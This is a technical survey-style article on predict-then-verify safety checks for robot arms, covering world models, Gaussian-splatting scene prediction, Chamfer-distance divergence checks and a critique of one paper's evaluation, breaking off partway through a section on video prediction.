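# Predict-then-verify safety checks for robot manipulation

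## What these checks do and the terms they use

Predict-then-verify checks are safety measures for robot arms that run on learned controllers. Software predicts how a planned movement will change the scene. If the predicted scene looks dangerous, the robot cancels or changes the movement. If the predicted scene looks harmless but the cameras then show something different, the robot stops, backs away or returns to an earlier position. Most of the measurements date from 2025 and 2026, when general-purpose controllers had become common but not dependable. According to *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, such controllers succeeded on 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks from their training and on 30 to 60% at new ones.

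A robot arm might have to put a mug on a shelf that already holds a glass. The system records camera images, joint angles and the gripper opening. From these and the instruction, the controller computes a short burst of motor commands, perhaps one second's worth, that would move the mug towards the shelf. A predictive model then estimates what the scene will look like after that second, for example with the mug above the shelf and the glass still upright. A test turns this prediction into a verdict. If the verdict is good, the arm moves. Otherwise the system holds the arm still, requests another movement from the controller or calls a person. While the arm moves, the system can compare new images with the prediction. The cycle then repeats for the next second.

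A system may include only one of the two tests. For example, *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs its check during the movement and treats screening beforehand as a separate, complementary stage.

### Policies, chunks and world models

Roboticists call the controller a policy, a function from what the robot observes to the action it takes. In slightly simplified notation from Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy is π(A | o), the probability of the actions A given the observation o, which consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's own state. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built from a model already trained on web images and text, so that it can follow instructions in ordinary language.

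A is usually a whole action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the policy outputs at once. Chunks help because large policies compute at only a few hertz, Kadam and Parsa note, while the robot needs commands at tens of hertz. Under standard chunking, as *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes it, the robot runs every action in the chunk before it plans again, so it may not react to problems along the way. Engineers call this open-loop execution. In an example from *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026), the gripper fails to grasp a bowl. With a single chunk of 64 actions and no check, the robot carried on and the error grew. With a check, the system discarded the rest of the chunk, planned again and completed the task.

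The predictor is a world model, which *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) defines as a system that estimates how task-relevant parts of the world will change, in particular when the robot acts on them. This definition excludes a plain policy, which outputs actions without predicting a future scene, and a reward model, which outputs only a score. The predicted scene z can be a video, a 3D scene built from many small coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids (Gaussian splatting), or a latent, which is a compact vector of learned features that represents an image or a scene. People cannot look at a latent directly, but they can compare two latents by the distance between them.

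A world model in this sense computes p(z | o, A), the distribution over the future scene z given the observation o and a chosen action chunk A. A world-action model (WAM) computes p(A, z | o), so it outputs the chunk and the future scene together. *ResWAM* (2026) uses essentially this form, with z as the latent scene at the end of the chunk. The difference matters for safety because an engineer can feed a world model any chunk, including a bad one, and see what future it predicts. According to *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026), a WAM's predicted future depicts the states that the chunk was meant to reach. This prediction is a natural reference to compare with camera images later, but it is weaker evidence beforehand that the chunk is safe, since a WAM that outputs a clumsy movement may well also output a picture of a neatly placed mug. The distinction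 between the two types is not absolute, since Kadam and Parsa describe one joint model that also runs with the actions fixed and then works as an ordinary world model.

### Why a small mistake can lead to a large one

Most policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and training fits the policy to the recorded movements. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that these recordings naturally consist of successes. A mug that has slipped sideways in the gripper is therefore out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The policy has no example of what to do there, and Xu and colleagues warn that its actions may be unreliable or even dangerous. A poor action then takes the scene further from the training data, which makes the next action worse.

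Moving objects even slightly can make a VLA fail. Kadam and Parsa report tests of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, on the simulated benchmark LIBERO. Both solved more than 90% of the standard tasks, but fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. The newer π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks. Training can reduce this problem, and some recent methods add failed attempts and human corrections to the data. Even ordinary demonstrations include some recoveries, and when Xu and colleagues pulled a towel out of place while a robot was folding it, the robot sometimes finished the job.

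### Testing before the movement and during it

A pre-execution check runs before the arm moves, so the system has no image of the outcome and must compare the predicted scene with a set of safety conditions. For the mug, these might be that the base rests fully on the board, the arm stays clear of the glass and no hand is in the path. Someone has to write the conditions down or train a model on labelled examples of them. The advantage is that a correct alarm comes before any damage. But the prediction may be wrong, or the conditions may not cover the accident. Some accidents also have causes that appear in neither the image nor the commands, such as a wet handle or a person who reaches in half a second later.

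An execution-time check can measure divergence, the difference between the predicted scene and the observed one, without needing a list of harms. *When to Trust Imagination* describes a simple version. While the robot executes a chunk of actions, a small network takes the latest image and the remaining predicted actions and frames, and outputs a trust score. The robot continues while the score is at or above a threshold and replans when it drops below.

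The difficulty is timing. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), any such signal must arrive within the control period, and the system must act on it. An alarm may save the mug as it slips, but only if it comes before the mug has left the gripper. Rollback, the usual remedy, returns the arm to an earlier pose but leaves the objects it moved where they are.

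Divergence is also different from danger. A shadow across the table can produce a large divergence without harming anyone. If the world model predicts that the mug will clip the glass, and it does, a check that only compares prediction with observation raises no alarm. Only a check that examines the predicted collision itself would catch it.

### Hazards, failures and how to count them

A hazard is a harmful physical event, such as a collision, a drop or a blade near a hand. A task failure occurs when the robot doesn't complete its task. If an arm sets a mug gently on the wrong shelf, it fails the task without causing a hazard. If it sets the mug on the right shelf but knocks a glass to the floor on the way, it causes a hazard, but a benchmark that checks only the mug records a success.

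Many papers measure only task failure. *SAFE* labels a run 1 if the robot does not accomplish the task and 0 if it does. In one failure it flagged on a real arm, the policy froze, although a motionless arm is usually safe. Good results on such labels are encouraging because slips and missed grasps often come before accidents, but they do not measure the share of hazards the detector would catch.

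The scores themselves are the same in either case. Suppose a check examines 300 planned actions, of which 100 are hazardous and 200 are safe:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The hit rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of hazards that a check catches. A check that catches 90 of 100 hazards has a hit rate of 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that the check wrongly flags. If it flags 20 of 200 safe actions, its false alarm rate is 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of safe actions let through, which in this example is (90% + 90%) / 2 = 90%. A check that never raises an alarm has a balanced accuracy of 50%. If only one action in a hundred were hazardous, its plain accuracy would be 99% even though it catches no hazards, so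 plain accuracy is a poor guide to safety.

All of these figures are for a single alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also flags more safe actions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots hit rate against false alarm rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous action gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing therefore gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against recall, another name for hit rate. In the table, precision is 90 of 110, or about 82%.

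Precision depends heavily on how rare hazards are. If the same check, with its 90% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate, is given 10,000 actions of which 100 are hazardous, it catches 90 hazards and raises 990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is right. AUPRC also depends on the share of hazards in the test set, while AUROC does not. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to that share, which is a third in the table and one per cent in the larger example, so an AUPRC figure means little without it.

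False alarm rates also depend on whether a paper counts runs or chunks. *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues count by run, so a successful run is a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold even once. A 10% false alarm rate per chunk is much worse than 10% per run. If errors were independent, about 88% of runs with 20 safe chunks would have at least one false alarm.

### From choosing actions to checking them

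Robots used predicted images to choose actions well before anyone used them to veto actions. *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (2016) proposed that a robot could try out several actions on predicted images and pick the best. Finn and Levine (2016) implemented the idea on a real arm in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*. They trained a video predictor on 50,000 pushes by ten robot arms, with no human labels. A user then marked a pixel on an object and a destination for it. The system sampled many action sequences, predicted where each would move the pixel, and drew new samples near the most promising ones. It executed the first action of the best sequence, took a new image and planned again.

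Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, extended the method to grasping, cloth and cluttered scenes. They also found that a planner using pixel-by-pixel comparison with a goal image matched the arm's position rather than the positions of smaller objects, because the arm and its shadow filled so much of the picture. Any check that compares raw images has the same problem, because a toppled mug covers few pixels.

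Visual foresight uses predictions to rank actions by progress towards a goal. The cost functions that Ebert and colleagues describe have no term for knocking over a second object, and the robot runs the best-ranked sequence even if every candidate is bad. The robot corrects its plan with each new image, but the method does not flag when the last prediction was wrong. Later work added checks on whether the predicted outcome is acceptable and whether the prediction matched what happened.

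### Monitors that predict no future scene

Other monitors look for signs of failure without predicting the scene. *SAFE* takes the internal features of the VLA's last layer and passes them to a network of one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. Training needs successful and failed runs, with one label per run. The better version of SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.78 across four simulated set-ups on tasks absent from the detector's training, compared with 0.74 for the best rival method. It added less than a millisecond per step.

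FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains only on successful runs. It learns what observations look like in those runs and scores how unfamiliar the current one is. Its most consistent score comes from a network that maps familiar observations to something close to standard random noise, so that unfamiliar ones land far from the centre. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms, but these averages use the best-scoring variant in each setting, so they overstate the performance of any single variant. An unfamiliar observation also does not always mean that the run is failing. When conditions changed on the real arms but the thresholds were still those set under the original conditions, most variants did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

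A third approach gives camera images to a vision-language model and asks it whether the robot is failing. The model can draw on general knowledge about objects, but *SAFE* considers querying a large model a serious burden for real-time control. Xu and colleagues compared their method with STAC, a detector by Agia and colleagues that combines a vision-language model with a test of whether successive chunks agree. They used only the test, to keep the comparison as close to real time as possible, but it still took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score.

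All three lack a reference for the chunk being executed. Liu and colleagues argue that a monitor with only observations cannot separate an action's expected effects from unexplained changes. For example, a mug moving half a metre is expected if the chunk carries it to the shelf, but alarming if the chunk is supposed to hold the arm still.

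## A complete check built on Gaussian splatting

*Self-Correcting Robot Manipulation via Gaussian-Splatted Foresight* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete execution-time check, with a predictor, a comparison, an alarm threshold and a recovery move. A network predicts the 3D shape the scene should have after the arm's next move. After the move, a depth camera measures the scene's actual shape. If the two shapes differ by more than the threshold, the arm returns to its previous pose. In the paper's example, a robot sweeps rubbish with a broom. If the rubbish is still there after the stroke, the arm returns to where the stroke began and plans again.

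They define a failure as a mismatch between the scene after an action and the scene the action should have produced. They argue that a failed action is often harmless in itself but can become catastrophic if the robot continues as though the action had worked. They also want to keep the policy from encountering the out-of-distribution states that can follow a failure.

### One check per move

The underlying policy follows PerAct, a design from *Perceiver-Actor* (2022). PerAct divides a cubic metre of workspace into a million cubes, each 1 cm wide, and picks the one the gripper should move to next. It also chooses the gripper's rotation, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and whether the arm should avoid obstacles on the way. The targets are keyframes, poses where the arm nearly came to rest in the demonstrations. A conventional motion planner finds the path to each one.

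Each action is therefore a whole move, such as going from above a jar down to its lid, rather than a short action chunk. The check runs once per move, after the arm has arrived. If a mug slips out of the gripper early in a long move, the check still doesn't run until the move ends.

### A scene made of ellipsoids

Gaussian splatting comes from computer graphics. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, used it to show photographed scenes from new viewpoints at 30 or more frames per second. The building block is the Gaussian primitive, a soft-edged ellipsoid that is densest at its centre and fades outwards. Its density at a point x is

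G(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the centre and Σ, the covariance matrix, sets how large the ellipsoid is, how far it stretches and which way it points. Kerbl and colleagues store Σ as a rotation R and a scaling S, with Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ. If training adjusted the entries of Σ directly, it could easily arrive at a matrix that describes no ellipsoid at all.

Pan and colleagues represent primitive i as gᵢ = (μᵢ, Σᵢ, cᵢ, αᵢ, hᵢ), which lists its position, covariance, colour, opacity and semantic feature. The semantic feature is a learned vector with information about what the primitive belongs to, such as a drawer handle or a tabletop.

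To draw an image, the renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the picture plane, sorts them by depth and blends them from front to back. Graphics programmers call this alpha-blending. The colour of pixel p is

C(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) … (1 − wᵢ₋₁)

where the Σ now stands for a sum, and wᵢ is the opacity of ellipsoid i multiplied by its density at that pixel. The product in brackets is the share of light that the ellipsoids in front let through. Suppose a red ellipsoid with weight 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with weight 0.5. Red contributes 0.6 of the pixel's colour, blue contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and whatever lies behind them supplies the remaining 0.2. Each step has a usable derivative, so a training program can compare the drawn image with a photograph and work out how to adjust every ellipsoid.

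Kerbl and colleagues fitted between one and five million primitives to many photographs of a single static scene. Their best-quality results took 51 minutes of training, which is too long for a robot to wait between moves. Pan and colleagues instead trained a network, called a regressor, to output 16,384 primitives directly from features of the current colour and depth images. During training, 20 extra simulated cameras supplied views from other angles. The training loss penalised differences in colour between the drawn and actual views, and differences between the semantic features and those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In use, the robot has only one front camera, so the network has to estimate the sides of objects that the camera can't see.

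### Predicting where each ellipsoid goes

A second network takes primitive i and the planned action a, and outputs a shift Δμᵢ and a rotation Δrᵢ. The predicted centre is μᵢ + Δμᵢ, and the rotation turns the ellipsoid. Colour, opacity, size and semantic feature stay the same, because Pan and colleagues treat every object as a rigid body. This assumption suits jars, blocks and drawers, but poorly describes liquids or a sponge under a gripper.

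However, the network computes a separate shift for every ellipsoid, and the equations do not force the ellipsoids of one mug to move together, so a predicted mug can stretch or break apart. Kreber, Mack and Stueckler (2026), in *Learning Action-Conditional and Object-Centric Gaussian Splatting World Models for Rigid Objects*, prevent this by grouping the ellipsoids into objects and predicting one rigid motion for each object. Their method needs an outline of every object in the images, which they took from the simulator or a segmentation model. They used the predictions for planning pushes and tracking, but did not build a failure check on them.

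Pan and colleagues trained the predictor on what happened after each action in 20 expert demonstrations per task. One part of the loss compares rendered images of the predicted scene with the views from the training cameras, and the other compares the predicted centres with the true 3D points. Because the demonstrations came from experts, the training data contained successful grasps and few or no failed ones. This probably helps the check. If a grasp will narrowly miss a drawer handle, the predictor is likely to forecast an open drawer anyway, so the closed drawer in the next depth image produces a large divergence. The same bias would make the predictor poorly suited to a pre-execution check, since it would predict a good outcome for a bad action.

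Most of this predictor's design appeared earlier in *ManiGaussian* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which also used primitives with a semantic feature, the rigid-body assumption and a network that outputs shifts and rotations. ManiGaussian used the predicted scene only in training, where having to forecast the next scene forced the policy's internal features to carry information about how objects move. It does not compare its forecast with the camera images while the robot works. ManiGaussian is the strongest baseline in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, and comparing the two scores gives a rough idea of what a run-time check adds.

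### Measuring the gap between two shapes

After the move, the depth camera gives a cloud of 3D points, P. The predicted centres form another cloud, P̃. The points have no labels that would pair them up, so the system uses the Chamfer distance, which pairs each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. As Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Density-aware Chamfer Distance as a Comprehensive Metric for Point Cloud Completion*, define it, the distance is

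d(P̃, P) = mean over x in P̃ of min ‖x − y‖ + mean over y in P of min ‖y − x‖

with the first minimum over all points y in P and the second over all points x in P̃. The first mean is large when the prediction contains material that is not there. The second is large when the camera sees material that the prediction lacks. Both are necessary. If someone left an extra box on the table, almost every predicted point would still find its partner, and only the second mean would register the box.

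Pan and colleagues give two reasons for comparing shapes instead of rendered colour images. Lighting changes colours but not geometry, and accurate colours also require more precise Gaussians, which makes the job harder for both networks. They tested the whole system on two tasks while changing the colour of the light, the colour and texture of the object, and the colour of the table. The robot's success rate at dragging an object with a stick was 96% under coloured light, the same as in the main test, and between 84% and 92% with the object and table changes. Its success rate at opening a drawer fell from 68% to 52% with a new object texture and to 64% with the other changes. These results fit the argument about lighting, but they only measure how often the robot finished the task. Pan and colleagues did not test a check that compares colours, so there is no direct evidence that one would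 have raised more false alarms.

The distance d uses only the Gaussians' centres, although colours, orientations and semantic features all help to train the networks. If two blocks of the same shape swap places, d is therefore near zero. Like any check that only compares prediction with observation, this one also does not detect when the arm presses the wrong button exactly as predicted.

### Why a small object hardly changes the score

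A mean over the whole scene dilutes local errors. The depth image has 128 × 128 pixels, or 16,384, which is also the number of points in the observed cloud. An object with 160 of those points fills about 1% of the image, a patch roughly 13 pixels square. Suppose the prediction is perfect except that this object has ended up 5 cm from its predicted place, ignoring the surfaces it hides or uncovers.

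Each of the object's 160 predicted points then has an observed point at most 5 cm away, because its own counterpart is there. Every other point has a distance of zero. The mean over the predicted cloud is therefore at most 160 × 50 mm / 16,384, or about 0.5 mm. The same holds in the other direction, so the sum of the two means rises by at most about 1 mm. The real increase is often smaller, because a displaced point's nearest neighbour may be on the table or another object. An error of 1 mm at every point in the scene could add up to 1 mm in each direction, twice as much as the misplaced object, even though a wine glass pushed 5 cm towards the edge of a table matters more.

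The arm is bigger, and if it covers 3,000 points and stops 3 cm short of its predicted pose, the mean in each direction can rise by as much as 5.5 mm. Ebert and colleagues had the same problem when they compared images pixel by pixel. Pan and colleagues say their pictures of predicted point clouds show that the method forecasts the arm's position.

*Enhanced 3D Shape Analysis via Information Geometry* (2025) contrasts the Chamfer distance with the Hausdorff distance, which keeps only the largest gap between the two clouds. The misplaced object could raise the Hausdorff distance to the full 5 cm, but so could a single faulty depth reading. Some definitions of the Chamfer distance, including the one in *GeoCD* (2025), square each gap before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. The misplaced object would then add up to about 24 mm² in each direction, while the 1 mm error across the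 whole scene would add at most 1 mm².

Pan and colleagues do not state which version they used, the units of the distance, or how they normalised it. Readers therefore cannot use the paper to convert the threshold of τ = 0.40 into centimetres or work out how far a glass would have to move to set off the alarm. Later systems avoid a fixed geometric average by training a network to make the comparison.

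### The rollback rule

If d exceeds τ, the robot executes a⁻ + ϵ, where a⁻ is the previous action and ϵ is a small random disturbance drawn from a normal distribution and scaled by 0.001. The disturbance is meant to keep the robot from returning to exactly the same state. PerAct chooses its action from the current observation alone, so the same view would tend to produce the same move and the same failure.

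An action includes a pose and a gripper setting. If the previous action was "hover above the mug with the gripper open" and the failed one was "go down and close", the rollback lifts the arm and opens the gripper so the robot can try again. This is a sensible response to a missed grasp, but it is less useful if the arm has knocked the mug over, because the mug stays on its side. The pseudocode does not limit the number of rollbacks, respond differently to recurring alarms, or check whether the path back is clear.

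The most important safety detail in the pseudocode is that the check runs after the robot acts. The robot observes the scene, chooses an action, executes it and observes the scene again before the algorithm estimates the Gaussians, predicts the future scene and calculates the distance. The check therefore cannot stop the first mistake. If the robot releases a mug beyond the edge of the shelf, the mug is on the floor before the calculation starts. At best, the alarm prevents the next action from making things worse, the danger that Pan and colleagues set out to address.

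The prediction needs only the first observation and the chosen action, so a system could instead compute it before the arm moves and look for collisions or falling objects in the predicted scene. Pan and colleagues include no such test, and their predictor might not be suited to one, since it learned from expert demonstrations.

### Success rates in simulation

All the experiments used RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The main test used ten tasks with 166 variations in the objects and their arrangement, a selection that comes from *GNFactor* (Ze, Yan and colleagues, 2023). The robot saw each scene through a single front camera that recorded colour and depth. Pan and colleagues ran 25 test episodes per task with three random seeds, and counted an episode as a success if the robot completed the task.

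Their system succeeded in 56.4% of episodes, compared with 44.4% for ManiGaussian, 41.6% for Act3D (another 3D policy), 34.4% for GNFactor and 22.4% for PerAct. These figures are from the best of three seeds for each method. Averaged over the seeds, the new system succeeded in 55.6% of episodes and ManiGaussian in 43.5%, so the gap is still about 12 percentage points. The ManiGaussian baseline looks fair, since Lu and colleagues had reported 44.8% on the same ten tasks. On six further tasks, such as hanging up a phone and throwing a ball through a hoop, the new system averaged 56.5% over the seeds and ManiGaussian 44.4%.

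Pan and colleagues also removed the self-correction module, and success on the ten tasks dropped to 38.0%. The change varied greatly with the type of task:

| Tasks | ManiGaussian | Without self-correction | With self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sub-goals (2 tasks) | 40.0% | 32.0% | 64.0% |
| More than ten moves (2 tasks) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Using a tool (3 tasks) | 58.7% | 58.7% | 70.7% |
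| Turning a tap | 48.0% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Closing a jar | 24.0% | 12.0% | 44.0% |
| Opening a drawer | 76.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| All ten tasks | 44.4% | 38.0% | 56.4% |

The long tasks are stacking blocks and putting an item in a drawer. With 25 episodes of each, the rise from 20% to 22% is one extra success in 50. This is disappointing, because a robot has more chances to go wrong in a long task, so a check should have more chances to help. Dilution may be part of the reason, as a misplaced block covers few points. The policy may also fail in ways that a second attempt does not fix, such as choosing the wrong block. Without a count of alarms, we cannot tell these explanations apart.

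Pan and colleagues introduce their method with the example of sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, but this was one of its weaker tasks. The system succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 60% for ManiGaussian and 64% for GNFactor. Small pieces of rubbish are the kind of object that a scene-wide average would overlook, although this one comparison cannot show that the average caused the lower success rate.

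### How much of the gain comes from the check

The rise from 38.0% to 56.4% is too large to be due to chance, which shifts a success rate measured over 250 episodes by about three percentage points. However, the alarm and the rollback may not have produced the whole rise.

The self-correction module also changes the training. After the first 3,000 iterations, Pan and colleagues train the policy and the Gaussian networks together, so training the Gaussian networks to reproduce images also shapes the features the policy uses to choose actions. Lu and colleagues found that this kind of training can help even without a check at run time. Their plain policy succeeded in 23.6% of episodes. Learning to represent the current scene with Gaussians raised that to 39.2%, and adding semantic features and future prediction raised it to 44.8%. *GaussianDream++* (2026) relies on the same effect and removes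 the parts that output Gaussians before deployment.

Pan and colleagues describe the version without self-correction only as their baseline framework. If this baseline lacked the Gaussian training as well as the rollback, some of the 18-point gain came from the training. The drawer-opening results give some reason to suspect this. Adding the module raised success from 36% to 68%, but ManiGaussian reached 76% with no check. However, the baseline scored well above PerAct's 22.4% and close to the 39.2% that Lu and colleagues obtained with Gaussian training for the current scene. It may therefore have had some of that training, or its image features may be better than PerAct's.

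One more experiment would settle the matter: run the fully trained network with its alarm switched off. Setting a very high threshold has the same effect. Pan and colleagues did vary the threshold, but stopped at 0.50:

| Threshold τ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 43.9% | 51.2% | 52.0% | 56.4% | 50.0% | 53.6% |

If rollbacks account for the whole gain, success should fall towards 38% as the threshold rises and alarms become rare. At a threshold of 0.50, success was still 53.6%, so either the check was still raising many useful alarms or the network performs well without them.

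Pan and colleagues conclude from these figures that the method is not very sensitive to the threshold, since success stays at 50% or more from 0.30 to 0.50. That seems right for success rates, and the drop at 0.25 makes sense if a strict threshold interrupts many good moves. But they tested the thresholds on the same ten tasks they used for the headline result, and adopted the one that scored highest. At the other thresholds from 0.30 to 0.50, the lead over ManiGaussian would have been between 5.6 and 9.2 points instead of 12.0. Most of the differences within that range are small enough to be chance. Choosing the threshold on one set of episodes and measuring success on another would give a fairer estimate.

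The experiments also lack a control with random rollbacks. Returning to the previous pose, with a little noise, gives the policy a second attempt from a slightly different view, which might help even if the alarms came at random. Comparing the system with a robot that rolls back equally often, but at random, would show how much the prediction contributes. Some studies of pre-execution checks include a similar control, in which the system rejects actions at random.

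Pan and colleagues report a standard deviation across seeds of 0.7 points for their system and 1.0 for ManiGaussian. Fresh test episodes for each seed should have produced a spread of two or three points by chance alone, so the seeds probably repeated much the same episodes with one trained network. Retraining the network can change the result far more. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Geometrically-Grounded Amodal 3D Representations for View-Generalizable Robotic Manipulation*, trained ManiGaussian with three seeds and obtained an average of 31.5%, plus or minus 8.5 points. They used twelve tasks and new table textures and object colours, so this average is not comparable with the 44.4%. The spread still suggests that a 12-point lead of one network over another, each trained once, is less reliable than the small standard deviations imply.

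The main paper has a larger gap as evidence about a safety check. Pan and colleagues report neither a hit rate nor a false alarm rate, so we don't know how many failed moves the check noticed or how many good ones it undid. They also didn't test on a real robot, although *Perceiver-Actor* and *GNFactor* had both done so. *Perceiver-Actor* describes its simulated RLBench cameras as noiseless, but a real depth camera adds noise and has trouble with glass and polished metal, and these errors would all affect d.

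They also did not count hazards. Each rollback adds a movement through a scene where objects are no longer where the robot predicted. A check of this kind could therefore raise both the success rate and the number of collisions, and the published figures would show only the higher success rate.

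## Ways to predict the future scene

Pan and colleagues trained a network that predicts the scene after a move directly from the scene before it, and outputs the result as ellipsoids. Other predictors simulate the physics step by step, generate a video, or forecast a latent state without decoding it into an image. The choice of predictor determines which sensors the robot needs, how long it waits for a prediction, and which accidents the prediction can represent.

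### Simulated physics with Gaussians attached

*Physically Embodied Gaussian Splatting* (Abou-Chakra, Rana and colleagues, 2024) represents each object on a table with both particles and Gaussians. The particles are small spheres, each with a mass and a velocity, that fill the object's volume and take part in a physics simulation. The Gaussians are fixed to the particles and give the object its appearance. A typical scene has about a thousand particles and ten thousand Gaussians.

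Before the robot starts, five depth cameras record the scene. A person marks each object in the images and states whether it is rigid or deformable, and software then fills it with particles. Modelling the objects takes 20 to 40 seconds. After that the system needs only three colour cameras, and it repeats this loop 30 times a second:

1. Software places the robot's particles where the measured joint angles put them.
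2. A physics step moves the other particles under gravity and their own velocity. It then separates particles that overlap, lifts any that have sunk into the table, and pulls each object back towards its original shape. This takes about 5 ms.
3. The Gaussians move with their particles, and a renderer draws what each camera should now see.
4. An optimiser compares the drawings with the camera images and shifts the Gaussians in five small steps to reduce the difference. This takes about 22 ms.
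5. The Gaussians return to where they were before step 4, and the shift becomes a force on the particles in the next physics step.

Abou-Chakra and colleagues call this a visual force. For particle i it is

fᵢ = K Σⱼ oⱼ (gⱼ − gⱼ⁰)

where the sum covers the Gaussians fixed to that particle, oⱼ is a Gaussian's opacity, gⱼ⁰ and gⱼ are its positions before and after the optimiser's shift, and K is a gain, which they set to 60. If the simulated mug lags behind the real one, the force pushes it forward. Because the push goes through the physics, the mug cannot pass through the table or the glass on its way.

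Here, a mismatch between prediction and observation corrects the model but doesn't change the action. If the mug slips in the gripper, the visual forces move the simulated mug to match, and the arm continues as before. To build a safety check on this loop, an engineer would have to record the size of the forces, or keep an uncorrected copy of the forecast, before the correction removes the mismatch. The optimiser may also adjust colours slowly, which would help such a check because a shadow need not register as movement.

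The correction greatly improves tracking. When a real robot pushed a single object, Abou-Chakra and colleagues measured an average error of 1.4 cm with visual forces and 31.7 cm with physics alone. The larger figure covers whole recordings, so it is a poor guide to the error in a one-second forecast. In one example lasting more than a minute, the physics-only simulation stayed close to the real scene for about four seconds before the simulated objects drifted off the table.

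Visual forces can also fail to correct large errors. In one real scene, the robot toppled a T-shaped block, but the simulated block stayed upright. The rendered image then differed so much from the camera image that small shifts of the Gaussians no longer led towards the block's true pose.

The same physics simulation could preview an action if it were given the planned joint positions instead of the measured ones. At 5 ms per step, one second of movement would take about 150 ms to simulate, and collisions would appear as contacts between particles. However, a preview has no images to correct it, so errors in the physical model matter more. Abou-Chakra and colleagues gave nearly every particle a mass of 0.1 kg, so a mug of 100 particles would weigh 10 kg. *PIN-WM* (2025) instead estimates mass, friction and bounciness from images of a few trial pushes.

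The method has two further gaps that matter for safety. It does not model cavities, so it treats a mug as a solid cylinder that a spoon cannot enter. It also gives particles only to objects marked at the start, so if a hand reaches in later, the simulated arm passes through it.

### Learned 3D predictors

*PhysMani* (Yun, Huang et al., 2026) estimates motion from live images instead of simulating forces. Four depth cameras supply the images, and about 30,000 Gaussians represent the scene, including the robot. A network gives each Gaussian three numbers for its linear velocity and three for its rotation. The resulting velocity field is divergence-free, meaning that it moves matter like an incompressible liquid, without changing its volume. Whenever new images arrive, the system adjusts the network until the moved Gaussians match them, which takes about 200 ms.

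The network takes a Gaussian's starting position and the time as inputs, but not the planned action, so the method extrapolates motion that is already under way. It can forecast where a cup on a rotating rack will be in half a second, but not whether the planned grasp will knock the cup off. Yun and colleagues use the forecast to help a policy aim at moving targets, and it raised average success on their 16 simulated tasks from 37.8% to 45.9%. Some of those targets move at up to about 2 m/s, or 40 cm during a single 200 ms update.

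*GWM* (2025) takes the robot's actions as input and moves the Gaussians with a diffusion model. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) also conditions on actions but doesn't use diffusion. Its 3D World Simulator takes a coloured point cloud from five cameras, three fixed and two on the robot's wrists. An encoder compresses the cloud into a coarse 3D grid of learned features. A second network takes this grid, a few earlier grids and the next action, and predicts the next grid. A decoder turns the predicted grid into particles with Gaussians, which software can render from any viewpoint, and into predicted readings from fingertip touch sensors.

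The fixed grid removes the need to track particles, because each cell stays in the same place whatever passes through it. Many 3D predictors follow each particle from frame to frame, which is hard when cloth folds over itself or a hand covers an object. Training needed about 200 recorded episodes, or two hours of data, for each task.

Wang, Chou and colleagues ran their model for 200 steps without new images on six real-robot tasks, including cloth folding, rope threading and part assembly. Its average Chamfer distance to the real scene was 7.72, compared with 10.43 for the best video model and 13.78 for the best particle model. For the manipulated objects alone, its average was 11.52, so the scene-wide average understates its error on those objects. A scene-wide average also hides a misplaced glass in the check of Pan and colleagues.

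The simulator runs at 50 steps per second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a person to steer it live. But a safety check needs the answer before the arm moves, and 16 steps would take about a third of a second. The model also covers only a workspace that someone sets by hand. Wang, Chou and colleagues assume that everything outside it stands still or moves predictably, which excludes a person leaning over the table. They warn that the cloth in their online demonstration looks strange if the user pushes the arms to places the training data doesn't cover. An unsafe action may well move the arms to such a place.

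### Video prediction and denoising

Video models need only ordinary images, an instruction and, in some designs, the action. Most of them generate the future by denoising, which means starting from random noise and removing it in stages. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* uses a version called flow matching. Let Z be the latent of the true future video and N a latent of pure noise. Training mixes the two,

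Zₛ = (1 − s) Z + s N

for values of s between 0 and 1, and teaches a network v to output the direction N − Z from the mixture, the current image and the instruction. To make a forecast, the system starts at s = 1 with pure noise. With T equal steps, it repeats

Zₛ₋₁/ₜ = Zₛ − v(Zₛ, s) / T

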